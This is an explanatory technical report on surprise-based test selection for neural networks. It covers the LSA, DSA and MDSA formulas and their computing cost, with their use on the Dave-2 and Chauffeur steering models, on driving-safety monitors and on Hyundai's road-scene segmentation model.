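# Surprise-based test selection for steering, road-scene segmentation and question answering

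## Surprise scores and the cost of labelling test data

Surprise-based test selection is a way of deciding which inputs to a trained neural network people should label or check first. A neural network consists of many simple numerical units, called neurons, and its behaviour comes from fitting adjustable weights to a large set of examples, the training data. For each input, every neuron takes some value, called its activation. The method calculates a surprise score, a single number that measures how much the activations for a new input differ from those for the training data. Testers treat a high score as a warning that the output may be wrong, and send the highest-scoring inputs to labellers first.

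Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2018) introduced the idea in *Guiding Deep Learning System Testing using Surprise Adequacy*. In software testing, "adequacy" means how well a set of tests exercises a program. Most of the early experiments used image classifiers, which put each picture into one of a fixed list of classes, such as the ten digits. Parts of the method depend on that list, which matters when the network does something other than classify.

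### Why testing needs labels

A network's output does not show whether it is right. To check it, the tester needs the correct answer, called the label, which a person has to supply for most tasks. Unlabelled inputs are usually cheap to collect, since a camera on a car records tens of thousands of frames an hour, but labelling them is expensive. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality* that several annotators typically check each label, and that fields such as medical diagnosis also need specialists.

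Labelling time varies enormously with the task. For the photograph collection MS COCO, *Speeding up the annotation process in semantic segmentation industrial applications* (2026) gives an average of 4.1 seconds to label a whole image and 10.1 minutes to label its pixels. Street scenes take longer. *The Cityscapes Dataset for Semantic Urban Scene Understanding* (2016) reports more than an hour and a half per finely annotated image, including checking, and the annotators of the driving data set *MUSES* (2024) spent 11,827 hours on 2,500 images. *Reducing DNN Labelling Cost using Surprise Adequacy*, by Kim, Feldt and colleagues (2020), estimates the cost of labelling road images from Google Cloud's price at the time, 87 US cents for each segment that one worker labelled. With five to ten segments per image, three workers per image and 24 frames per second, labelling one second of video would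 cost roughly 300 to 600 dollars.

Another way to reduce labelling costs is to have a model propose labels and people check only some of them. *Open-Vocabulary Models and Label Propagation for Uncertainty-aware Pseudo-Labeling of Object Detection Datasets* (2026) estimates that this is much cheaper than fully manual annotation, but someone still has to decide which labels to check.

Labelling randomly chosen test inputs wastes most of the effort when the network is good. If the network is right 95% of the time, 200 random labels reveal about ten failures. So testers try to rank the unlabelled pool by how likely the network is to fail on each input. Li and colleagues distinguish prioritisation, which orders the whole pool, from selection, which takes a subset within a fixed budget. However, prioritisation can also be used for selection, by taking inputs from the top of the ranking until the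 budget is reached.

*AdaStop* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives a rule for when to stop labelling. If each label costs *c* and each discovered fault is worth *v*, the tester stops once the estimated rate of new faults per label falls below *c*/*v*. For example, if a fault is worth twenty times the cost of a label, the tester stops when an estimated fewer than one label in twenty exposes a new fault. Across the paper's experiments, 9–31% of the labelling budget was enough to find 65–84% of the faults.

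### The activation trace

A neural network has layers of neurons, and each layer computes its values from those of the layer before. The tester picks an ordered set of neurons *N*, usually one layer. The activation trace of an input *x*, written $\alpha_N(x)$, is the vector of values those neurons take when the network processes *x*, so a layer of 128 neurons gives a trace of 128 numbers. Recording the trace is easy because the network already computes these values on every run.

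The tester compares each new input's trace with a reference set, the traces of the training inputs. With a classifier, it often makes sense to restrict this set to training inputs that the network puts in the same class as the new input, because a picture may look ordinary among all the training pictures and still be very odd as a picture of a cat.

Surprise-based selection assumes that networks make more mistakes on unfamiliar inputs. Kim, Feldt and Yoo (2023) tested this assumption in *Evaluating Surprise Adequacy for Deep Learning System Testing* by sorting the test images of several classifiers by surprise. Accuracy was lower on sets built up starting with the most surprising images than on randomly chosen sets, and higher on sets built up starting with the least surprising. However, an input can have a very high surprise score and still be pointless to test, such as a traffic sign given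 to a classifier of animal photographs.

### Three formulas

Likelihood-based surprise, LSA, asks how densely the reference set fills the region around the new trace. It uses kernel density estimation, which places a small smooth hill on every training trace, averages the hills, and reads off the height at the new point:

$$\hat f(x)=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{x_i\in T}K_H\big(\alpha_N(x)-\alpha_N(x_i)\big),\qquad \mathrm{LSA}(x)=-\log \hat f(x)$$

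Here *T* is the set of training inputs, $K_H$ is the hill (a Gaussian function), and the bandwidth *H* sets its width. The minus sign makes rare traces score high. The estimate can fail when some neurons hardly vary, so Kim and colleagues drop neurons whose variance falls below a threshold, by default $10^{-5}$.

Distance-based surprise, DSA, compares two distances. Let $x_a$ be the training input whose trace lies nearest to that of *x* among those with the same predicted class. Let $x_b$ be the training input of any other predicted class whose trace lies nearest to that of $x_a$. Then

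$$\mathrm{DSA}(x)=\frac{\lVert\alpha_N(x)-\alpha_N(x_a)\rVert}{\lVert\alpha_N(x_a)-\alpha_N(x_b)\rVert}$$

If the new trace lies 1 unit from its nearest neighbour, and that neighbour lies 4 units from the nearest trace of another class, DSA is 0.25. If the first distance increases to 3 units and the second stays the same, DSA rises to 0.75. The formula uses the network's predicted class for *x*, so the tester can compute DSA without a human label.

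Mahalanobis-distance surprise, MDSA, is a later addition. Kim and colleagues introduced it in their 2020 study with the carmaker Hyundai, because LSA becomes slow when the reference set is large. MDSA replaces the individual training traces with a summary, their mean $\mu$ and their covariance matrix *S*, which records how much each neuron varies and how the neurons vary together:

$$\mathrm{MDSA}(x)=\sqrt{\big(\alpha_N(x)-\mu\big)^{\top}S^{-1}\big(\alpha_N(x)-\mu\big)}$$

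The inverse matrix $S^{-1}$ rescales distance by the usual spread in each direction. Take a trace of just two neurons that vary independently, with mean (0, 0) and variances 4 and 1. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) both lie 2 units from the mean in ordinary Euclidean distance. Their MDSA scores differ:

$$\sqrt{2^2/4}=1\qquad\text{and}\qquad\sqrt{2^2/1}=2$$

The first neuron has a standard deviation of 2, so it is often 2 units from its mean and (2, 0) is unremarkable. The point (0, 2) is more surprising, because a deviation of 2 is twice the second neuron's usual spread. Anyone implementing MDSA should use the formula from the 2020 paper, because the 2023 article omits the inverse. As printed there, the formula would score (2, 0) at 4 and (0, 2) at 2, ranking them the wrong way round.

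Summarising the training traces with a single mean and covariance can make MDSA miss unusual inputs. If the traces form two separate clusters, their mean can lie in the empty space between them, and a trace at that mean gets an MDSA of zero although nothing in the training data resembles it. LSA would give it a high score. If the task has classes, fitting a separate mean and covariance for each one reduces the problem.

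### Which formulas work without classes

DSA requires classes because it divides by the distance to another class. Dropping the denominator doesn't solve the problem. As Kim and colleagues argued in 2018, a trace can be some distance from a particular training trace and still lie in a crowded region, in which case it isn't surprising. LSA and MDSA need only a set of reference traces, though using classes can sharpen their scores.

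This report concerns three kinds of task outside ordinary classification. In a regression task, the network outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as a steering angle for a camera image. In semantic segmentation, it assigns a class to every pixel of an image, such as road, lane marking or vehicle in a street scene. In span-based question answering, it receives a question and a passage, and chooses the first and last words of the answer from the passage.

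Testers can use LSA and MDSA for steering angles, but not DSA. Uncertainty scores such as entropy don't work either, because they measure how evenly a model spreads its output probabilities over the possible classes, and a network that outputs a single angle has no such probabilities. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared 15 selection methods in *Empirical Insights of Test Selection Metrics under Multiple Testing Objectives*, and had to leave five of them, including DSA and entropy, out of the steering experiments. The case for surprise scores is therefore stronger in regression than in classification, where testers can get an uncertainty score with almost no extra work.

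Segmentation has classes, but they belong to pixels, while testers send whole images to labellers. In question answering, the network chooses between positions in a passage. These make poor classes because the seventeenth word of one passage has nothing in common with the seventeenth word of another. Both tasks also yield many traces per input, one for each pixel or word, and the tester must combine them, or their scores, into one value for the whole input. This step is called pooling, and a single-label image classifier doesn't need it.

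### From scores to a labelling queue

Whatever the task, the procedure is much the same:

1. Choose the layer whose neurons will supply the traces.
2. Run the training data through the network and store the traces, or their mean and covariance, as the reference set.
3. Run each unlabelled input through the network and compute its surprise score.
4. Sort the inputs from the highest score to the lowest.
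5. Label from the top until the budget runs out. Inputs at the bottom can wait, or go unlabelled.

How well surprise scores work depends on which layer of the network they are computed from. Kim and colleagues tested this in 2023 by using the scores to detect adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to make the network fail. The last hidden layer, just before the output, gave the best detection in only 17 of 57 cases, although it might seem likely to carry the most useful information. They found no general rule for picking a better layer.

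On classifiers, how well the queue works depends heavily on the formula. Zhang and colleagues selected between 50 and 200 inputs at a time, 125 on average. Across 22 classification settings, the DSA selections contained an average of 105 wrong predictions, against 59 for entropy. LSA did far worse. On the smallest of their handwritten-digit classifiers, it found 6.25 errors on average, slightly fewer than the 6.75 from random picking, while DSA found 45.25 and entropy 64.25. This is a problem for tasks other than classification, because DSA, which did best across the 22 settings, doesn't transfer to them.

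Li and colleagues judge surprise-based methods as a whole more harshly. They score each ordering by how early the failures appear in it, on a scale where a random order gets about 50. On unaltered test data, their surprise-based orderings scored between 49 and 61, and entropy scored between 78 and 91. However, they built the surprise-based orderings using surprise coverage instead of sorting inputs directly by surprise score. Surprise coverage divides the range of scores into buckets and credits a set of inputs according to how many buckets it fills. An ordering built this way includes familiar inputs along with surprising ones, so we should expect it to perform close to random. The result is therefore weak evidence about ranking inputs directly by score.

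A queue that is good at finding failures gives a poor estimate of how common they are. In the comparison by Zhang and colleagues, accuracy estimates from DSA selections were off by 73 percentage points on average, while those from random samples were off by about 2. A tester who also wants to know the network's error rate needs a separate random sample.

### Computing cost

The method is meant to cut the cost of labelling, but computing the scores also takes time. DSA measures the distance from each new trace to every relevant trace in the reference set, and LSA sums over the same traces, so the work for both grows with the number of training inputs times the number of test inputs. Weiss and Tonella call this a major shortcoming of most surprise scores in their replication study, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization* (2022). MDSA avoids most of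 this work because, once the mean and the inverse covariance are in memory, each new score takes a few matrix operations. On SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, Kim and colleagues needed 1,805 seconds for DSA, 325 for LSA and 16 for MDSA.

They also tried shrinking the reference set by drawing random samples of the training data. They recomputed the scores and compared the new ranking with the original by rank correlation, which is 1 when two orderings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated. With 10% of the training data, the calculation ran 5.28 times faster on average, and the mean correlation works out at 0.92 over the fifteen combinations of model and formula that produced a score. The table gives the correlation at 10%, with the speed-up in brackets. Dave-2 and Chauffeur are steering models, and the rest are image classifiers named after their data sets. ImageNet, with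 1.28 million training images, was a separate experiment and is not included in those averages.

| Model | LSA | DSA | MDSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.94 (7.0×) | 0.88 (11.2×) | 0.98 (1.4×) |
| SVHN | 0.98 (6.5×) | 0.92 (13.4×) | 0.99 (1.6×) |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.95 (5.3×) | 0.80 (10.3×) | 0.98 (2.5×) |
| CIFAR-100 | failed | 0.83 (8.6×) | 0.64 (1.8×) |
| Dave-2 | 0.92 (7.9×) | not applicable | 0.99 (1.1×) |
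| Chauffeur | 0.97 (2.7×) | not applicable | 1.00 (1.3×) |
| ImageNet | failed | not run | 0.75 (9.5×) |

The weak entries are the two data sets with many classes. CIFAR-100 is probably weak because a 10% sample contains too few images per class. It has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, so the sample leaves about 50 per class, and each trace has 64 values. A covariance matrix estimated from 50 points in 64 dimensions has no inverse. With a 30% sample, about 150 images per class, the MDSA correlation recovers to 0.96. The correlation seems to depend on the number of traces in each class relative to their length, so a flat 10% rule can mislead.

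On ImageNet, the full MDSA calculation took more than four hours, while the calculation with a 10% sample took 27 minutes. Running the training images through the network to collect their traces took most of that time, and every formula requires this step.

Better code also makes scoring faster. Weiss, Chakraborty and Tonella (2021), in *A Review and Refinement of Surprise Adequacy*, rewrote the original program without changing what it computes. They processed inputs in batches, used several processor cores, and collected predictions and traces in one run of the network instead of two. The time needed to score the 10,000 MNIST test images with DSA on a desktop computer fell from 2 minutes 12 seconds to 4 seconds, a saving of 97%. The best saving for LSA was 60%, with no saving on the desktop. Kim, Feldt and Yoo now direct users of their code to the faster version.

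Surprise is still the slower option where an uncertainty score is available. Zhang and colleagues measured average selection times of 597 seconds for DSA and 239 for LSA, compared with 52 for entropy. A few minutes of computing adds little when a person needs an hour and a half to label one street scene, but the difference matters more when each label takes seconds.

### Randomness in training

A network's weights start from random values, and some layers behave randomly during training, so two runs of the same procedure produce networks with similar accuracy but different activations. Surprise scores are computed from those activations, and Weiss and colleagues investigated how much the scores depend on this randomness.

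They trained 100 identically designed networks on MNIST and used surprise to tell ordinary test images from adversarial ones. They measured the chance that a randomly picked altered image gets a higher score than a randomly picked ordinary one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For LSA, this averaged 0.924 and ranged from 0.882 to 0.963 across the networks. DSA did better and varied less, averaging 0.971 with a gap of 0.023 between the best and worst networks. On images with realistic damage, such as altered contrast, both did worse (0.779 for LSA, 0.835 for DSA) and varied less. The bandwidth in the density estimate also affected how much LSA varied. Standard rules for setting it, including Kim and colleagues' default, kept the variation low.

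Weiss and colleagues recommend computing LSA on several independently trained networks and averaging the results. That suits a researcher comparing methods, but a tester with one finished network would have to train more and, for anything larger than a digit classifier, this may cost more than the labels it would save. MNIST is a small, clean data set, and spotting altered images is not the same as predicting errors, so the size of the effect may well differ elsewhere. Still, if a published LSA result comes from a single trained network, several hundredths of its detection score could be due to luck.

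## Steering-angle prediction with Dave-2 and Chauffeur

Kim and colleagues applied surprise scores to regression from the start. Their 2018 paper includes two networks that predict a steering angle from a car's camera images. Their 2023 article uses the same networks and adds MDSA and a second round of experiments.

### The data and the two networks

The images come from a challenge that the online school Udacity ran in 2016. A camera filmed the road while a person drove, and each frame is labelled with the driver's steering angle at that moment. Recording the drive produces these labels automatically, whereas someone has to draw the regions of a street scene by hand. Kim and colleagues used 101,396 images for training and 5,614 for testing.

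Dave-2, designed by Nvidia, predicts a steering angle from a single picture. Five of its nine layers are convolutional, which means they slide small filters across the picture. Chauffeur, an entry in the Udacity challenge, uses a convolutional network to extract features from each picture and a recurrent network to combine those features over time. According to *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021), Chauffeur predicts each angle from the previous 100 images.

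Kim and colleagues report a mean squared error, the average squared difference between predicted and recorded angles, of 0.09 for Dave-2 and 0.10 for Chauffeur. Ul Haq and colleagues assume that the angle scale runs from −1 to 1, with 1 meaning 25 degrees, although they found no official statement of the unit. On that scale, Chauffeur's mean squared error of 0.10 means a typical error of about 8 degrees. But when Ul Haq and colleagues ran Chauffeur on the 5,614 test images, they measured a root mean square error of 0.092, or 2.3 degrees. Kim and colleagues' 0.10 may therefore be a mislabelled root mean square error, though a difference in set-up could also explain the discrepancy.

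### One picture, one trace

Kim and colleagues took one activation trace per picture from a single convolutional layer in each network. Such a layer computes a value for every filter at every position in the picture, normally many thousands in total. But the researchers count only 1,560 neurons in all of Dave-2 and 1,940 in Chauffeur, which makes sense only if each filter counts as one neuron, presumably with its values averaged over the picture. If so, the trace records how strongly each filter responded overall, but not where in the picture it responded.

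Chauffeur's trace comes from the convolutional part, so it describes only one picture, while the steering angle depends on a hundred. An unusual sequence of individually ordinary pictures would therefore get ordinary surprise scores.

Kim and colleagues did not compute DSA for either network because steering angles are continuous and have no classes. A tester could create classes by splitting the angles into left, straight and right, but two almost identical images with angles just on either side of a boundary would then belong to different classes. DSA would divide by the tiny distance between them and be artificially high.

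### How much of the surprise range the tests covered

In the first steering experiment, Kim and colleagues measured how adding altered road images changed surprise coverage, the percentage of score buckets that a set of images fills. They divided the range between two chosen limits into 1,000 buckets. Starting with the 5,614 test images, they added altered images in three batches and recomputed the coverage after each one.

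The altered images for Dave-2 came from DeepXplore, a tool that modifies an image until separately trained networks give different outputs for it. There were three batches of 700 images. Images in the first batch had one black rectangle over part of the road, those in the second had several, and those in the third had changed lighting. The altered images for Chauffeur came in batches of 1,000 from DeepTest, which applies random combinations of shifts, rotations, blurring and changes in brightness or contrast. The table gives coverage in percent from both papers.

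| Model and formula | Limits | Test images | + batch 1 | + batch 2 | + batch 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dave-2, LSA, 2018 | 0 to 150 | 30.0 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 76.0 |
| Dave-2, LSA, 2023 | 0 to 80 | 38.8 | 48.3 | 55.4 | 61.0 |
| Dave-2, MDSA, 2023 | 0 to 150 | 45.2 | 56.1 | 64.4 | 73.5 |
| Chauffeur, LSA, 2018 | 0 to 5 | 48.9 | 53.5 | 56.1 | 58.4 |
| Chauffeur, LSA, 2023 | −70 to 0 | 47.2 | 49.5 | 54.1 | 55.8 |
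| Chauffeur, MDSA, 2023 | 0 to 130 | 49.5 | 52.1 | 56.0 | 57.7 |

In the 2018 experiments, surprise coverage for Dave-2 rose from 30% to 76%, with lighting changes accounting for about three quarters of the rise. An older measure, which counts the neurons whose values pass a threshold, was less sensitive to the same images, rising only from 79.6% to 83.1%.

Still, these percentages are weak evidence that surprise finds useful tests. Adding images can never lower coverage, and Kim and colleagues did not add a batch of ordinary road images for comparison. They also set the limits by hand. For Chauffeur's LSA scores, the limits were 0 and 5 in 2018 and −70 and 0 in 2023. LSA is negative wherever the estimated density exceeds 1. The two ranges don't overlap, yet the coverage was almost the same.

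### Retraining Dave-2

Kim and colleagues then tested whether surprise can guide retraining, which is further training of a finished network on extra examples. They divided the altered images into four overlapping groups by surprise score: the lowest quarter of the range, the lower half, the lower three quarters, and the full range. For each group, they trained Dave-2 for five epochs, or passes through the examples, on 100 images drawn at random from that group. They measured the error on all the altered images of that type and repeated the experiment 20 times. They left Chauffeur out because they could not resume its training.

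| Altered images | Before | Lowest quarter | Lower half | Lower three quarters | Full range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One rectangle, LSA, 2018 | 0.4212 | 0.0586 | **0.0540** | 0.0554 | 0.0553 |
| Several rectangles, LSA, 2018 | 0.0964 | **0.0539** | 0.0562 | 0.0544 | 0.0561 |
| Lighting, LSA, 2018 | 0.3822 | 0.0573 | **0.0560** | 0.0570 | 0.0601 |
| One rectangle, LSA, 2023 | 0.1520 | 0.0708 | 0.0804 | 0.0759 | **0.0589** |
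| Several rectangles, LSA, 2023 | 0.1290 | 0.0649 | 0.0623 | 0.0615 | **0.0600** |
| Lighting, LSA, 2023 | 0.2490 | 0.0763 | 0.0668 | 0.0616 | **0.0602** |
| One rectangle, MDSA, 2023 | 0.1520 | 0.0801 | 0.0770 | 0.0691 | **0.0622** |
| Several rectangles, MDSA, 2023 | 0.1290 | 0.0628 | 0.0636 | 0.0653 | **0.0597** |
| Lighting, MDSA, 2023 | 0.2490 | 0.0678 | 0.0690 | 0.0609 | **0.0579** |

In 2018, retraining worked very well, and the choice of range made little difference. On images with one black rectangle, the error fell from 0.42 to about 0.055 whichever range the examples came from. The full range never gave the lowest error. It gave the highest on images with changed lighting, but the best and worst ranges differed there by only 0.004, which is less than the variation between repeated runs.

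In the 2023 results, by contrast, the full range did best in all six comparisons, by between 0.001 and 0.012 over the next best. The starting errors also differ greatly (0.15 instead of 0.42 for one rectangle), so either the altered images or the trained network probably changed between the two papers.

Neither set of results supports choosing retraining images by surprise. Drawing at random from the full range is close to ignoring the scores, because it excludes only images beyond the outer limits. Where the full range did best, near-random selection therefore beat the three options that made real use of surprise. No run used only the most surprising images, which a tester working down a queue would label first. The errors after retraining are also somewhat understated, because the test images include the 100 used for retraining and Kim and colleagues recorded the lowest error from each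 run.

In 2018, Kim and colleagues concluded that surprise can guide retraining. By 2023, having added more classifiers to the comparison, they warned against relying on surprise alone to guide it, because an unfamiliar image is not necessarily a useful addition to the training data.

### Does surprise track the steering error?

For classifiers, Kim and colleagues sorted test images by surprise and showed that accuracy fell as the scores rose. They report no such test for steering. The 2018 paper includes a few sample pictures that DeepTest made for Chauffeur, grouped by low, medium and high LSA. The high-LSA pictures are harder for a person to make out. This suggests that heavy distortion raises LSA, but it doesn't show whether Chauffeur steers worse on those pictures.

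The 2023 article adds samples for MDSA and for Dave-2. Some of the high-scoring Dave-2 pictures look almost undistorted but have a brownish tinge, which Kim and colleagues suggest is rare in the training data. Their high scores could be useful warnings or false alarms, and only the steering error would show which. All 5,614 test images have recorded angles, so a tester could easily check by ranking the images by surprise and by size of error, then comparing the two orders.

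In the 2023 article, the rank correlation between LSA and MDSA is 0.73 for Dave-2 and 0.88 for Chauffeur, so the two formulas would rank noticeably different images first for Dave-2. MDSA was again much faster, taking 0.08 seconds for Dave-2 and 0.14 for Chauffeur, compared with 68 and 92 seconds for LSA. Kim and colleagues recommend MDSA for general use because it is faster, but the steering results don't show which formula is better at finding wrong angles.

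Neither paper estimates how much labelling surprise-based selection would save for steering. There may be little to save when a human drives, because the driver's steering angle can be recorded as the label. Driving the car, on a road or in a simulator, is the expensive part of testing a steering network, and a surprise score would be valuable if it could indicate which drives to run or when to intervene.

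### From a wrong angle to a car off the road

The experiments so far are all offline tests, in which the network processes stored images and its outputs don't affect later images. In an online test, the network steers a car, usually a simulated one, and each command changes the next image. An offline error therefore matters to safety only if it carries over when the network is driving.

Ul Haq and colleagues tested Chauffeur and two other Udacity entries, Autumn and Komanda, both offline and online. They generated 90 driving scenarios with different roads, weather and traffic. An offline result was acceptable if the average error stayed below 2.5 degrees, and an online result was acceptable if the car stayed within about a metre of the lane centre. They chose the two limits to match. At 30 km/h a car covers 22.5 metres in 2.7 seconds, a cautious estimate of a driver's reaction time, and a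 heading 2.5 degrees off moves it about a metre sideways over that distance.

The two kinds of test disagreed in 63.3% of Chauffeur's scenarios, 60.0% of Komanda's and 45.5% of Autumn's. For Chauffeur, the disagreement ran entirely in one direction:

| Chauffeur, 90 scenarios | Small offline error | Large offline error |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed near the lane centre | 18 | 0 |
| Strayed too far | 57 | 15 |

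Small steering errors add up. In one example, the predicted angle was always off by less than a degree, but the car still ended up more than 1.5 metres from the lane centre. Offline tests miss this because every stored image shows the car where it should be, even if the network steered badly a moment earlier.

This is a serious problem for surprise-based selection on stored images. Even if a surprise score ranked Chauffeur's 90 scenarios perfectly by offline error, checking every scenario above the 2.5-degree limit would uncover only 15 of the 72 unsafe drives. A large offline error does seem to reliably indicate an unsafe drive, with only two exceptions across the three networks, both close to the limits. However, this is less impressive given that most of the drives were unsafe anyway.

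These numbers may not apply directly. The offline figure is an average over a whole drive, which can hide a short burst of bad steering, whereas surprise is calculated for each image and might reveal the burst. Chauffeur also seems to perform poorly on simulated images. When Ul Haq and colleagues matched simulated sequences with real ones, the average errors agreed to within 2.5 degrees in 66.3% of pairs for Chauffeur, compared with more than 95% for each of the other two models. Chauffeur may therefore do better on real roads than its 72 unsafe drives suggest.

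Offline tests would still save time if they showed which simulations a tester could skip, since one simulation took up to 20 or 30 minutes. Ul Haq and colleagues looked for conditions under which offline tests and simulations agree. Their best rule, for Chauffeur on straight roads with a paved surface beside them, held 71% of the time. The two kinds of test disagreed in 95% of cases for Autumn on curved roads. The researchers concluded that offline results could not safely replace any of the simulations.

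A weakness of online results is that they depend on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), Dave-2 sometimes moved into the left lane in the BeamNG simulator when a very short stretch of road led into a left turn, but it stayed in its lane in the other simulators.

### Warnings during the drive

If stored images predict so little, a tester could compute a score while the car is moving and treat a rise as a warning. Surprise has more alternatives here than on stored images. Entropy needs class probabilities, but *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (Weiss and Tonella, 2022) describes two other kinds of uncertainty score that work for regression. A deep ensemble is a set of networks trained from different random starting weights, and its score is the spread of their answers. Monte Carlo dropout runs one network several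 times on the same input, with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and measures the spread of the answers. Weiss and Tonella add that researchers mostly judge such monitors by the network's own errors, although the purpose is to prevent failures of the whole system.

Grewal, Tonella and Stocco (2024), in *Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification*, did look at whole-system failures. They used recordings of simulated drives in which Dave-2 left the road 265 times. Some failures happened in rain, snow, fog or darkness, to a Dave-2 trained only in sunshine. Others happened in sunshine, to copies of Dave-2 with deliberate training faults. Each monitor's alarm threshold was set on normal drives, and the monitor then had to raise an alarm one, two or three seconds before the car left the road.

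They compared ensembles and dropout with two earlier monitors. SelfOracle uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses a picture and rebuilds it, and treats a poor reconstruction as a sign of an unfamiliar scene. ThirdEye uses attention maps, which mark the parts of the picture that influenced the steering most. Recall is the share of failures that a monitor caught, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct. F3 combines the two but gives recall much more weight. All figures in the table are percentages, and the first three columns average over the three warning times.

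| Monitor | Precision | Recall | F3 | F3 at 3 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 50 | 96 | 94 | 94 | 84 |
| Ensemble of 10 | 79 | 96 | 92 | 85 |
| Ensemble of 5 | 78 | 94 | 90 | 80 |
| Dropout, 32 runs | 37 | 92 | 76 | 69 |
| SelfOracle | 60 | 79 | 75 | 61 |
| ThirdEye | 24 | 88 | 66 | 62 |

An ensemble of just five networks beat every non-ensemble method and took 2.5 milliseconds per image, compared with 12.8 for SelfOracle. The main drawback is having to train the extra networks.

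A measure of how unfamiliar an image looks works well when the scene has changed but poorly when the network itself is at fault. This difference matters for surprise, but the averages don't show it. In the most extreme weather and lighting, SelfOracle, which uses such a measure, scored 92, while the ensembles of five and ten scored 87. On the faulty copies of Dave-2, driving in familiar sunshine, SelfOracle scored 57 and the ensembles scored at least 93.

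Grewal and colleagues did not test activation distance, so we can only guess where LSA or MDSA would fall in this table. Like SelfOracle, both measure unfamiliarity, but they do so inside the steering network, so they might respond to some of its faults. If a faulty network is the only one available, though, its reference traces contain the same fault, and its mistakes may look normal by comparison.

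### Unfamiliar activations in newer driving systems

The closest test of surprise itself used newer systems. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Advani, Hogale and Kumar (2026) studied VAD, which plans a car's path for the next three seconds from camera images, and LaneSegNet, which maps the surrounding lanes. They fitted a density model to activations from the training data and scored new frames by negative log-likelihood, much as LSA does. The model is a mixture of 32 or 64 Gaussians, so it also avoids the problem MDSA has from using a single mean.

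For VAD, a frame counted as a failure if the planned path averaged more than 2 metres from the human driver's or hit something the human had avoided. The density score detected these failures little or no better than guessing, which would give a failing frame a 0.5 chance of scoring higher than a good one. That chance was 0.500 with activations from the image layers and 0.526 with activations from VAD's bird's-eye view of the scene. On LaneSegNet's errors in lane shape, the same approach reached 0.636 to 0.729.

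Pooling may explain part of the gap. LaneSegNet's best result came from averaging the bird's-eye activations separately over each quarter of the scene. For VAD, Advani and colleagues averaged over the whole scene, which discards information about position, as Dave-2's traces appear to do. They also report no density score for VAD's planning layer, which is nearest to its decision. That layer contains useful information, since a small network trained on its activations to recognise failures reached 0.844.

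But a monitor that used only the car's own motion, the driving command (such as "turn left") and VAD's planned path, with no access to activations, did better still, at 0.900. Adding the planning activations gave 0.890, a difference too small to be meaningful. Because the planned path is half of the definition of failure, using it could give a monitor an unfair advantage. Advani and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison on whether the planned path touched the edge of the road, which depends on map data that the monitor lacked. The monitor without activations still scored higher, at 0.818 against 0.780 for the activations.

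They also found that a monitor can score well just by telling curves from straight roads. For failures where the planned path ended up pointing the wrong way, the driving command alone scored 0.795, because such failures are common in turns and rare elsewhere. Within sharp turns, every monitor performed close to chance. Any test of surprise on Dave-2 or Chauffeur should include the same check, since a training set of mostly straight road would make every bend look surprising.

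Advani and colleagues used recorded drives, so they counted disagreements with a human driver as failures, not crashes. Other researchers have used monitors of this kind in simulators, where the car responds to the model's output. The monitors in *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) are trained to recognise planner outputs that tend to lead to collisions, and their warnings trigger the brakes. *Structured Representation Probing for Risk Anticipation in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) pairs the activations of VAD and two other planners with the collisions, missed red lights and wrong turns that each one produced on 220 simulated routes. The main advantage of surprise for a system that has rarely failed is that it needs only the training data, while both of these approaches need recorded failures.

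Neelofar and Aleti (2024), in *Towards Reliable AI*, object that neuron-based measures require the network and its training data, which people testing a complete car can't always get. They propose instead judging a set of simulated drives by how varied the drives are and how much of the range of possible situations they cover, and report that these measures correlate very strongly with the number of bugs found. Naziri and Stocco (2025), in *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, also don't use activations. They project the car's movement a short way ahead to spot near misses, then run small variations of those scenes. In the CARLA simulator, this method exposed 38% more failures than an existing failure predictor and took less time.

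## Scoring pixels and images in Hyundai's segmentation model

Kim and colleagues checked whether surprise rises as segmentation gets worse, but not whether it rises with steering error. Their 2020 study was a joint project of KAIST in South Korea, Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden and Hyundai. They computed surprise scores for a model that Hyundai's research and development division had trained to divide road scenes into lanes, road markings, vehicles and other regions.

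The images are video frames from very wide-angle (fisheye) cameras on a data-collection car, recorded in various road conditions and at different times of day. The first data set has 16,549 training images and 2,186 test images, with hand-drawn labels in 12 classes. All the scoring results below come from it. A later, larger data set, which the researchers used for retraining, has 14 classes because the annotators separated wheels from vehicle bodies and visible structures from the rest of the area beyond the road.

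Some of the 12 classes differ only in colour or shape, so Kim and colleagues put white, blue and yellow lane lines in one group and five types of road marker (arrows, shapes, characters, numbers and crosses) in another. They kept road surface, vehicles and "void" (everything outside the road) as separate classes, and dropped toll-gate markers, which appeared in only 32 test images. Because void areas have no consistent appearance, the researchers expected surprise to work badly on them.

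### A trace for every pixel

The model takes an image of 512 by 336 pixels and returns a class for each of its 172,032 pixels. (The paper says "over 17K" pixels, apparently a slip for 172K.) Its convolutional layers first shrink the image to a grid of 64 by 42 positions, 2,688 in all, and compute a vector of features at each one. The next layer turns each vector into a set of class probabilities. The model then enlarges the result to the size of the original image.

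This makes it hard to score pixels directly. The labels cover 172,032 pixels, but there are only 2,688 feature vectors, one for every block of 8 by 8 pixels. The researchers needed to match vectors with labels to build a separate reference set for each class. Without separate sets, the score would measure how much a pixel resembles all the training pixels together, and they expected that to be extremely noisy.

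They solved this by adding a layer that enlarges the feature vectors with the same algorithm the model applies to its probabilities. Each pixel then has its own activation trace and label. The layer only supplies traces, so it doesn't change the model's segmentation.

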